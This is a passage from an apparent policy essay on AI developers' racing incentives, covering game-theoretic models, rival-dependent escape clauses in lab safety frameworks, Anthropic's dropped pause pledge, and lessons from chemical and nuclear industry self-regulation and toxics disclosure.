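| **Lab A is fast** | A gets 8, B gets 2 | 3 each |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by going fast and only 6 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 3 by going fast and 2 by being careful. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both go fast and get 3, although each would get 6 if both were careful. Promising each other to be careful doesn't help by itself, because each lab still gains by breaking the promise.

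Now suppose that a lab that goes fast has a probability p of being caught and suffering a loss L, such as a fine or the loss of customers. This lowers the expected payoff from going fast by pL. Against a careful rival, a fast lab expects 8 − pL, so being careful is better once pL exceeds 2. Against a fast rival, it expects 3 − pL, so being careful is better once pL exceeds 1. Being careful is therefore better whatever the rival does once pL exceeds 2.

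If L is 10, the chance of detection, p, has to be above 20%. If L is 3, it has to be above two thirds. If L is 0, transparency changes nothing, because a lab still gains by breaking its promise even when everyone can see it. When p × L is between 1 and 2, each lab does better by doing the opposite of the other, so weak enforcement may leave one careful lab competing with one fast one.

Suppose the 2 points a lab gains by going fast against a careful rival are worth $1 billion. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would then cancel only 0.002 points of that gain, so the lab would still do better by going fast even if it were certain to be caught. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, or 3 points, which would make caution the better choice if the chance of detection were above two thirds.

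Labs also compete repeatedly, so a rival can retaliate. Suppose each lab is careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast for good. A lab that breaks the arrangement gets 8 once and 3 in every later round, instead of 6 each time. Staying careful is better if the chance of another round is above 40%. If the rival needs two rounds to notice the breach, that chance has to be above 63%. Slow detection therefore makes restraint harder to sustain, even if every breach is eventually discovered.

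The problem changes if the lone fast lab gets 5 instead of 8, perhaps because customers avoid it or because it is more likely to cause a disaster that would ruin it too. A lab now prefers to be careful if its rival is careful, since 6 is more than 5, but still prefers to go fast if its rival does. This is an assurance game, in which credible information that the rival is careful can be enough to make a lab careful. With these numbers, a lab should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful.

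The debate about shared rules is largely about whether the labs are in a one-off prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. They need detection and penalties in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game, reliable information about each other's conduct may be most of what they need.

### Knowing more about rivals

Information can also do harm. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied a race to build the first very powerful AI. Their model works like this:

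1. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum. A higher maximum means that skill matters more and that cutting corners matters less.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
3. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the AI first.
4. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
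5. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on "enmity". At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for some sample cases.

| Teams | Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
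|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability choose full safety, because taking risks would add too little to their chance of winning. When they know every team's capability, the leader sets its safety according to how close the second team is. If it leads by 0.3, it cuts its safety to 0.3 to stay in front, and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. A close race is therefore dangerous because the leader knows it is close. The third row is an exception, because when teams dislike each other less, letting everyone see every team's capability can be safer than letting each team see only its own.

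The secrets in this model are about capability. A report on whether a company followed its safety rules need not reveal how close it is to its rivals, so the model does not imply that AI developers should stop publishing risk reports. The teams in the model also choose their level of safety only once, so none of them can observe a breach and respond to it.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that secrecy makes it harder for competing firms to restrain development. In their model, two profit-seeking firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from standing still to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the best model is ahead of safety research, the firms risk a disaster that permanently ends both their profits. At low risk, both firms race. At high risk, restraint is stable but permanent racing isn't, because a leader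 gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, much as in an assurance game.

The boundaries between these cases depend on how quickly safety improves. Suppose a firm's own development raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's development lowers them at a rate of 1, and the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. If safety advances at half of full speed, restraint becomes possible at a disaster rate of 0.5 per unit of time, and permanent racing stops being stable above 1. If safety advances at nine tenths of full speed, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. When safety advances faster, firms give up less growth by waiting for it, so a much smaller danger is enough to make them wait.

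Fudenberg and Koh then assume that neither firm can see its rival's newest model until release. A firm can use this delay to build a lead before the rival can react. With safety at half speed, a discount rate of 3 and a disaster rate of 0.75, restraint is possible under their formula only if the delay is shorter than about 0.27 units of time. At a disaster rate of 0.9, the delay can be as long as 0.61. They suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay. To do so, METR would have to give competitors useful information, which Anthropic made its redactions to avoid.

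Both results can be right. Frontier labs compete through a series of releases, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's approach, but a lab that expected one breakthrough to give it a decisive lead would be closer to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The two models also differ less on safeguards than on capability. In both, learning that a rival kept its filters on would not make a lab more reckless.

### Conditions for cooperation and voluntary commitments

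Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote about such races in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and mostly treat companies as interested only in profit, which they regard as a worst case. They name five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust that the other side will be careful. The other four change the payoffs in the assurance game above, and so change how much trust a lab needs.

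| Change | Example | Confidence in the rival needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| Joint caution becomes more valuable | 6 rises to 7 | 33% |
| Being the only careful lab costs less | 2 rises to 2.5 | 33% |
| Being the only fast lab gains less | 5 falls to 4 | 33% |
| Racing becomes worse for both | 3 falls to 2.5 | 33% |

This makes the theory useful for policy, because a government doesn't have to make labs trust each other completely. It could reward caution, penalise a lab that races ahead alone, or help a careful lab catch up. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety in the same way. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make unsafe products costly for those companies.

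They acknowledge that their division into cooperating and defecting is crude, since a lab can be somewhat careful or can neglect safety unintentionally. It may also be unclear whether a rival has broken an agreement, which makes retaliation hard to justify. Very rapid progress could turn a repeated game into something closer to a single round, which would remove much of the reason to build trust.

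*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens if companies can choose whether to promise anything. It uses an evolutionary model, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing best. Pairs of players race for a large prize. Unsafe development is faster and cheaper, but a player who chooses it may suffer a setback and lose everything.

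If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the model's outcome depends on the risk of a setback. When that risk is below 33%, unsafe development is better for the players as a group, and they choose it. When it is above 78%, safety is better for the group, and they choose that instead. Between these thresholds, safety would be better for the group, but players drift towards unsafe development. A rule that punishes every unsafe player helps in this middle range, but it can also suppress useful risk-taking when the risk of a setback is below 33%.

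Voluntary commitments work better in the model because only players who promised to be safe can be punished for taking risks. A player who refuses to promise can go fast, but its rival then knows it hasn't promised and can go fast too. In the middle zone, the most successful strategy is often to promise safety, keep the promise if the other player has made it too, and punish players who break theirs. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the player being punished, some players start to promise safety and break their word. A similar system works if an outside institution does the punishing.

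Han and colleagues therefore give a reason to value voluntary commitments if they come with sanctions. But in their model, both players in a pair have to agree before the promise takes effect, and an injured player or institution can recognise a breach. The 2023 White House commitments had neither feature. The disaster in the model also hurts only the player who took the risk, so "better for the group" doesn't account for harm to anyone outside it. If an AI accident could harm the public, a risk that both companies would accept might still be far too high.

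### Which game are the labs in?

People who favour racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which criticises them, sets out their ranking of the outcomes for a lab, from best to worst: racing alone, joint restraint, joint racing and holding back alone. But nobody has measured these payoffs for frontier labs, and a small change in them can reverse the conclusion in favour of racing.

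*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a model of two countries to show how sensitive the ranking of outcomes is to the size of the prize for pulling ahead. In its example, each country gets 2.5 if both hold back, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it races alone. The 3.2 depends on a prize worth 4, which rivals would split equally if neither pulled ahead. If the prize were worth less than 2, the same formulas would make joint restraint better than racing alone. The paper says that "no evidence guides" the size of this prize. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about whether racing alone is better than joint restraint, because one expects the first advanced AI to bring lasting dominance and the other expects rivals to catch up within months.

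Experiments provide some evidence about how people behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people compete in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by one step, and an unsafe choice by one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more in that round, whatever the opponent did, but added to the player's own chance of a setback at the end. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted nine rounds on average, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game.

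The experimenters had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher. They found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. They then searched the data from 338 people for other patterns. The clearest was that the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the statistical support was weaker.

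This suggests that people respond to each other's caution even when a single round of the game resembles a prisoner's dilemma. The result is encouraging for shared rules, but the experimenters did not plan the analysis in advance. A paid volunteer who falls half a step behind also faces a very different decision from a company with billions of dollars invested and a board to answer to.

The companies' own conduct suggests that their incentives depend on the safeguard. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, including its filters for weapons-related requests, in May 2025. In explaining its 2026 policy, Anthropic says that it did this on its own at a reasonable cost, and that some other companies have since adopted similar filters. Being careful may therefore have been the better choice whatever rivals did. Anthropic expects stronger safeguards to be different. It cites a RAND report's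 conclusion that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from governments.

If a company paused for a long time, a rival could take its customers and staff. The same company might therefore be willing to filter dangerous requests even if its rivals didn't, to adopt expensive security if they did the same, and to pause only if somebody could punish a rival that carried on.

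Statements by chief executives are weaker evidence. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators' involvement. A lab in an assurance game would say this while it waited for its rivals, but a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say it, since it would like its rivals to slow down whatever it intends to do itself. A lab's offer to let rivals or their auditors inspect its work would be stronger evidence.

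### Escape clauses tied to rivals

Several safety frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards because of what a competitor has done.

| Framework | What sets off the clause | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a system at High or Critical without comparable safeguards | Reduce its own safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
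| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Decide not to adopt its own protocols | None in the clause itself |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Reduce its own safeguards | Invest in making the case for regulation to the US government |

OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check because the company has to announce its use. The requirement to keep protections above the rival's also prevents two companies from each undercutting the other under the same clause. But the least careful company can still set the standard for everyone. If a rival releases a dangerous model with half of OpenAI's protections, OpenAI could reduce its own to just over half. If another releases one with a quarter, OpenAI could reduce them again. Only the requirement that overall risk should not meaningfully increase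 would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that requirement is met.

Google DeepMind's wording is much looser. It doesn't specify how many developers must adopt similar protocols, how similar those protocols must be, or whether Google would tell anyone if it changed its mind. A company with thirty competitors around the world can always find one that hasn't adopted a comparable framework.

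GovAI points out that Anthropic's clause was originally narrower. In 2023 it applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The 2024 version extended it to any rival about to cross one of the thresholds without similar safeguards.

Meta does something similar without a separate clause. Stelling and colleagues note that Meta clearly promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat. If a competitor has already released a model that could help with the same attack, Meta's model is no longer unique, and the promise may not cover it. A regulator could easily miss that the promise depends on what other companies have already released.

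These clauses have a sensible purpose, since withholding a dangerous capability from one company's customers may protect nobody if it is already freely available elsewhere. The argument is stronger for a capability that anyone can download than for one that another company offers behind weak filters, because that company might fix its filters or withdraw its model. None of the clauses in the table clearly distinguishes these two cases.

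### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's first policy as saying that its safety levels "implicitly" required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic removed that language in February 2026, without ever having had to choose between pausing and letting careless rivals pass it. The current policy says that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

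Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If it paused alone, Anthropic argues, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. According to Semafor, an executive told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

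The company also says its tests were less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. A company that isn't sure whether it has crossed a threshold can still be cautious, but it will struggle to persuade competitors and governments to follow. Anthropic adds that political interest had shifted from safety towards competitiveness.

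GovAI also points out that the old pledge gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. The public may benefit more from an honest report that the risk is too high than from a strict rule that discourages the company from writing one.

Some readers of the policy, whose reactions thezvi summarises, concluded that Anthropic had broken its word and that safety commitments by AI labs were now worthless. Others asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. Someone defending Anthropic's change on LessWrong conceded that people had easily come to believe the company had made a binding promise to pause, and that the company was responsible for this. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly told him more than a dozen times that the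 promise was binding.

The critics are right that Anthropic benefited from a promise people thought was firm, since it could use the promise to help recruit staff and reassure governments. The escape clause is only a partial defence, because few people read footnotes when several employees are telling them something simpler. But GovAI's researchers had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They first reacted negatively to the retreat, then came to prefer an open one to a promise that the company would abandon under pressure.

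Their comparison of the old and new starting points matters more than the question of blame. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if it found that rivals were careless. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and will raise them if it finds that rivals are careful, or if it has a clear lead. The evidence about rivals is usually unclear, and in that case Anthropic had to be careful under the old policy but can go ahead under the new one.

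### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to the current policy sets out what Anthropic promises to do in response to competitors. Two of its promises could lead to a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, which could roughly replace or dramatically speed up a large team of top researchers:

- **If Anthropic has a clear lead,** it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
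- **If every relevant competitor can make such an argument,** it will delay as needed until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that a rival has introduced at a similar or lower cost, but it will not necessarily delay to do so.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that developers are most tempted to cut corners in such a race. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it hasn't promised to. It keeps its ASL-3 protections for weapons risks whatever its rivals do.

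The promises may already matter. The policy's threshold for automated research is meant to match its definition of a "highly capable" model, and in November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, partly because of the models it expected to build. If Anthropic expects to develop a highly capable model soon, outsiders can reasonably ask whether it thinks that it has a clear lead, that all its rivals have strong safeguards, or neither.

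Conditional promises can support cooperation in theory. Each side commits to being careful if the other makes the same commitment, so neither has to go first. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes how researchers have formalised this idea, but warns that the parties have to reveal their strategies to each other, which may be impractical. For an AI developer, that could mean showing a rival its safeguards, its test results and its rules for deciding whether to release a model.

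An otherwise sensible promise to match careful competitors can fail if it requires too much evidence that they are being careful. In the assurance game above, a lab should be careful once it is more than 50% confident that its rival will be. If both labs insist on 90% confidence, and each is only 70% confident about the other, both go fast and get 3. If they had accepted 70%, both would have been careful and got 6. Anthropic requires "strong evidence" before its own promise to match careful competitors takes effect.

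A condition that covers every competitor is harder still to satisfy. If five competitors each have a 90% chance of being careful, independently of the others, the chance that all five are careful is only 59%. The promise might work between two leading labs but fail once a third or fourth company catches up.

The opposite danger is that each company uses the others as an excuse to weaken its own commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all loosened their pause pledges at about the same time. They might have copied one another or responded separately to the same commercial pressure. Either way, any of them that wants to weaken its framework can now point to the other three.

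A company can also tie a promise to a rival's success. In its charter, quoted by Askell and colleagues, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level general AI before it does. This would remove the incentive to race at the most dangerous moment. But OpenAI would decide which projects were safety-conscious and how close they had come, and its investors would have billions of dollars at stake in that decision.

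A conditional promise is most likely to help if the company isn't the only judge of whether the condition is met. For example, two labs could name the same evaluator, agree on what it will inspect, and promise to keep their stronger safeguards unless it reports a breach by the other lab. Unclear evidence would then be a reason to keep the safeguards. Either lab could still leave the arrangement, but not by quietly deciding that the evidence of its rival's compliance was too weak.

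### Do common rules remove the penalty for caution?

Supporters of common rules point out that a careful lab in a prisoner's dilemma cannot improve matters by being more principled. When its rival is careless, being careful lowers the lab's own payoff from 3 to 2 and raises its rival's from 3 to 8. A lab that keeps making this sacrifice may lose the money and researchers it needs to influence the industry. A rule that actually binds both labs removes the two outcomes in which only one is careful. That leaves a choice between 6 for each and 3 for each, so even a lab that cares only about profit should want the rule.

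This argument is convincing if the rule covers every lab that matters and somebody enforces it. It underlies the autumn 2026 proposals for a common limit on AI capability, and it explains why a law can achieve what a sincere chief executive cannot. But if the rule binds four labs and leaves out a fifth, the original problem returns, with the fifth lab going fast.

Sceptics reply that voluntary common rules are cheap talk, meaning messages that don't change anyone's payoffs, including the sender's. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that plans to go fast will sign as readily as one that plans to be careful, so its rival learns nothing from the signature. Shared rules in the chemical and nuclear industries have had very mixed results, partly because of enforcement.

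The objection also applies to assurance games, as the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990. In the version above, a lab that has decided to go fast gets 5 if its rival is careful and 3 if its rival is fast. It therefore wants its rival to be careful, and will say "we'll be careful if you are" whether or not it means it. A promise is informative only when making it is worse for a lab that intends to break it than for one that intends to keep it.

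Some commitments create risks for companies that behave badly. In California, a company that publishes a specific rule can be fined for breaking it, and letting in an auditor is riskier for a company with something to hide. A joint statement that creates neither risk deserves most of the sceptics' criticism. It might still help labs agree on what "careful" means, which they would need to do before anyone could detect a breach.

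A third group warns that intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz among these critics. Fixed costs are one way this could happen. A $20 million safety review takes 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million. Han and colleagues also warn that heavy regulation can leave a market to a few big companies.

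Large companies could profit from slowing down together even if AI posed no danger. In the example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, each side gains 1.5 from joint restraint before the cost of monitoring, with 0.9 coming from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from spending less on development. A cartel would find the 0.6 just as attractive. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, because fewer competitors usually means less danger in their model, but a competition authority would normally try to prevent such mergers.

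Whether a rule protects incumbents depends on what it requires. A limit on the most capable models constrains the leader most and gives smaller companies time to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up. A rule that requires every developer to buy the same expensive audit burdens smaller companies most and helps the leader stay ahead. California's revenue threshold avoids much of this problem, although a small company could in principle train a dangerous model.

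*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fierce competition can distort how labs weigh the costs and benefits of responsible development, and suggests that they work together on safety research. Shared research raises fewer concerns about cartels than an agreement to delay new models, because it gives customers safer products without necessarily holding back supply. If a government also wanted labs to agree on delays, it could set the limit itself, open the checks to newcomers on equal terms, and forbid the labs to discuss prices or customers during negotiations.

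## What happened when other industries policed themselves?

Game theory can show what would make a shared rule work, but not whether real companies would keep it. American chemical makers and nuclear power companies have policed themselves since the 1980s, after disasters that hurt the reputation of every firm in their industry. The nuclear companies seem to have done much better, largely because a plant that ignored its peers risked higher insurance costs and scrutiny from a regulator that could shut it down.

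### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones. Jennifer Nash, who has studied industry self-regulation, finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

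The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required all members to take part. It had six codes with more than 100 practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and dealing with neighbours. The codes listed things to do but didn't set results to achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

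The management scholars King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They had data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996:

1. They added up each plant's reported releases of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more poisonous ones. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
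2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release.
3. They scored each plant on how far it was above or below that estimate, so that a plant making synthetic fibres did not look bad merely because fibre-making is dirty.
4. They averaged the scores of each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and compared how members' and non-members' scores changed from year to year.

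In 1990 members were dirtier than non-members, even after this adjustment, and they then improved more slowly. The industry's total releases, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began improving faster.

King and Lenox also ran a version of the test that compared each firm only with itself, and there the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That version relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down. Economists who later compared statistically similar plants between 1988 and 2001 estimated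 that taking part had raised the toxicity-weighted pollution of members' plants by about 16%.

Free-riding probably explains much of this. Suppose 100 equal companies share one reputation, and each could spend $10 million on cleaning up. Each company's cleanup would bring the industry $50 million in goodwill, shared equally. If all of them spent the money, each would pay $10 million and gain $50 million. But a company that spends it alone gets back only a hundredth of the goodwill it creates, or $500,000. Each company does better by leaving the work to the others, as in a prisoner's dilemma with 100 players.

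The label also appealed particularly to companies with bad records, which are the most likely to face campaigners and lawsuits. Membership let them argue that they followed accepted practice. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because companies that all display the same label are harder to tell apart. Their evidence on who joined is not conclusive, however, because everyone in the trade association had to adopt the programme. The dirtier membership of 1990 may only reflect which companies already belonged to the association, and King and Lenox found little difference between those that joined later and existing members. Large, well-known companies were also more likely to take part, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

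In 2002 the industry responded that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it made outside certification compulsory for the whole programme. King and Lenox had hoped such a change would help, and economists could now test whether it did.

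Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with non-members before and after the change. They found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect either. The researchers could have missed a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare, but they should have detected a large one.

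The likely reason is that certifiers could confirm a plant had a system for managing pollution without checking whether it polluted less. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports both outside audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but it gives no figures for non-members, so readers can't tell whether the programme contributed to the fall.

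### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes the companies' support for INPO to a recognition that any one company's actions affect all of them. Political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, which takes its title from the same idea, describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

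Around 2010, when 26 companies ran 104 reactors, INPO inspected every site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest worked at other companies' plants and came for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week or two reviewing their findings. They also watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO paid its own staff industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

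INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. A 5 meant a plant's problems were serious enough to shut it down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and revealed everybody's grades. Any executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. Later, at a larger dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1. About 40% of plants got that grade, and a former executive compared getting a 1 to winning an Academy Award.

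INPO has since added more continuous monitoring. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place explains that a company can use a common set of indicators to compare the reactors at one plant, or its whole fleet, with the rest of the industry.

Plants faced financial and regulatory pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer could see the grades and charged well-graded plants lower premiums. It also required its customers to belong to INPO or show that they had equally good oversight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could close a plant.

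The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how these pressures worked together. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, and workers were sleeping on duty. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but it remained dissatisfied with the owner, Philadelphia Electric. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric proposed a plan for restarting it, a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several of the company's leaders lost their jobs in 1988. Other companies concluded that INPO had real power, but INPO had needed the commission's intervention to achieve this result.

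The public saw almost none of this. INPO kept its grades and reports confidential on the grounds that people speak more freely in private, and in 1993 it won a nine-year court battle over their confidentiality. Rees obtained internal documents only because one nuclear operator, the Tennessee Valley Authority, is a federal agency and has to answer freedom of information requests. In the mid-1980s, a review the industry had commissioned recommended naming the best and worst plants. The companies rejected that recommendation and accepted all the others. Secrecy may have made inspections franker, but for more than two years people living near Peach Bottom were unaware of what INPO knew about the plant.

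It is also hard to say how much safer INPO made the industry. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and by about 2010 workers' collective exposure to radiation had fallen to roughly a sixth of its level in the 1980s. But every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did, and the federal regulator tightened its own rules over the same period. INPO also did not prevent the near-disaster at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had corroded a large hole in the reactor vessel's lid. The case for INPO depends mainly on Rees's detailed account of how it changed people's behaviour, which is persuasive but isn't a controlled test.

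### When a regulator is watching

A regulator's presence can influence whether a company keeps its promises, even if the regulator never imposes a penalty. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to policing themselves under an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, and the study examined which of them followed through.

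Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. A company that promises something to escape a particular punishment may lose interest once the danger has passed, while regular inspections continue. Facilities with a history of breaking the rules were also significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement.

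Facilities that volunteer without being threatened may have been better run from the start, which would make the threat look more harmful in this comparison than it was. The finding about poor compliers still matters, because the public most needs reliable promises from those companies.

The White House accord of 2026 is hard to place on this scale because its signatories were under heavy political pressure but faced no legal penalty for breaking it. Government inspectors also don't regularly visit AI developers as they visit factories. Even California mostly has to learn of a breach from the company, its staff or a watchdog. If AI companies behave like the facilities that Short and Toffel studied, routine inspection of all six would do more to make them keep their promises than another warning from the task force.

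### The Toxics Release Inventory

King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because both had to report the same things to the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, partly in response to Bhopal. Factories with at least ten employees must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release into air, water and soil, if they handle more than a set amount of it. The list had grown to 581 chemicals by 2007, according to *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The EPA publishes each plant's figures, but the inventory doesn't limit releases, so any effect has to come from what people do with the information.

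King and Lenox measured a drop of nearly half in the chemical industry's reported releases. Across all industries in the inventory, roughly 22,000 facilities reported releasing 56% less into the air in 2015 than in 2005, according to EHS Today's *Air Emissions of Toxic Chemicals from Industrial Facilities Down More Than Half* (2017). There are good reasons to discount such figures, which people often cite as proof that publicity works.

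Companies estimate their own releases, sometimes wrongly. In 2006 researchers compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match what the monitors recorded. They also checked the reports against Benford's law, a pattern found in many sets of real measurements, in which about 30% of the numbers start with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit it. A later test of the inventory did find the expected pattern, which makes widespread use of made-up figures unlikely. But the test can't detect every kind of error. If all the factories reported exactly half of what they released, the first digits would still follow the same pattern.

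Errors can also make a plant look worse than it is. The data showed a hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland, but when ProPublica sent a reporter to investigate, it turned out not to exist.

The reporting threshold can also make releases appear to fall more than they did. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds of a chemical and releases 2,000 of them. If it reduces its use to 9,900 pounds, it falls below the usual threshold of 10,000 and can stop reporting. Its recorded releases then drop to zero, although it may still be releasing nearly as much as before.

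Even the real reductions had several causes. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, the economist Linda Bui studied oil refineries and concluded that people had overstated the inventory's effect. She gave more of the credit to ordinary limits on other pollutants, such as those that cause smog, because these limits had also reduced toxic emissions. She thought any effect of disclosure most probably came from state and local governments using the data, so bad publicity may have mattered less.

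Disclosure rules can also weaken. GAO warned in a 2007 report that the EPA's decision to let more facilities file a short form would leave many communities with less information. Congress reversed that decision in 2009, but a company can change its own safety framework without persuading a legislature.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

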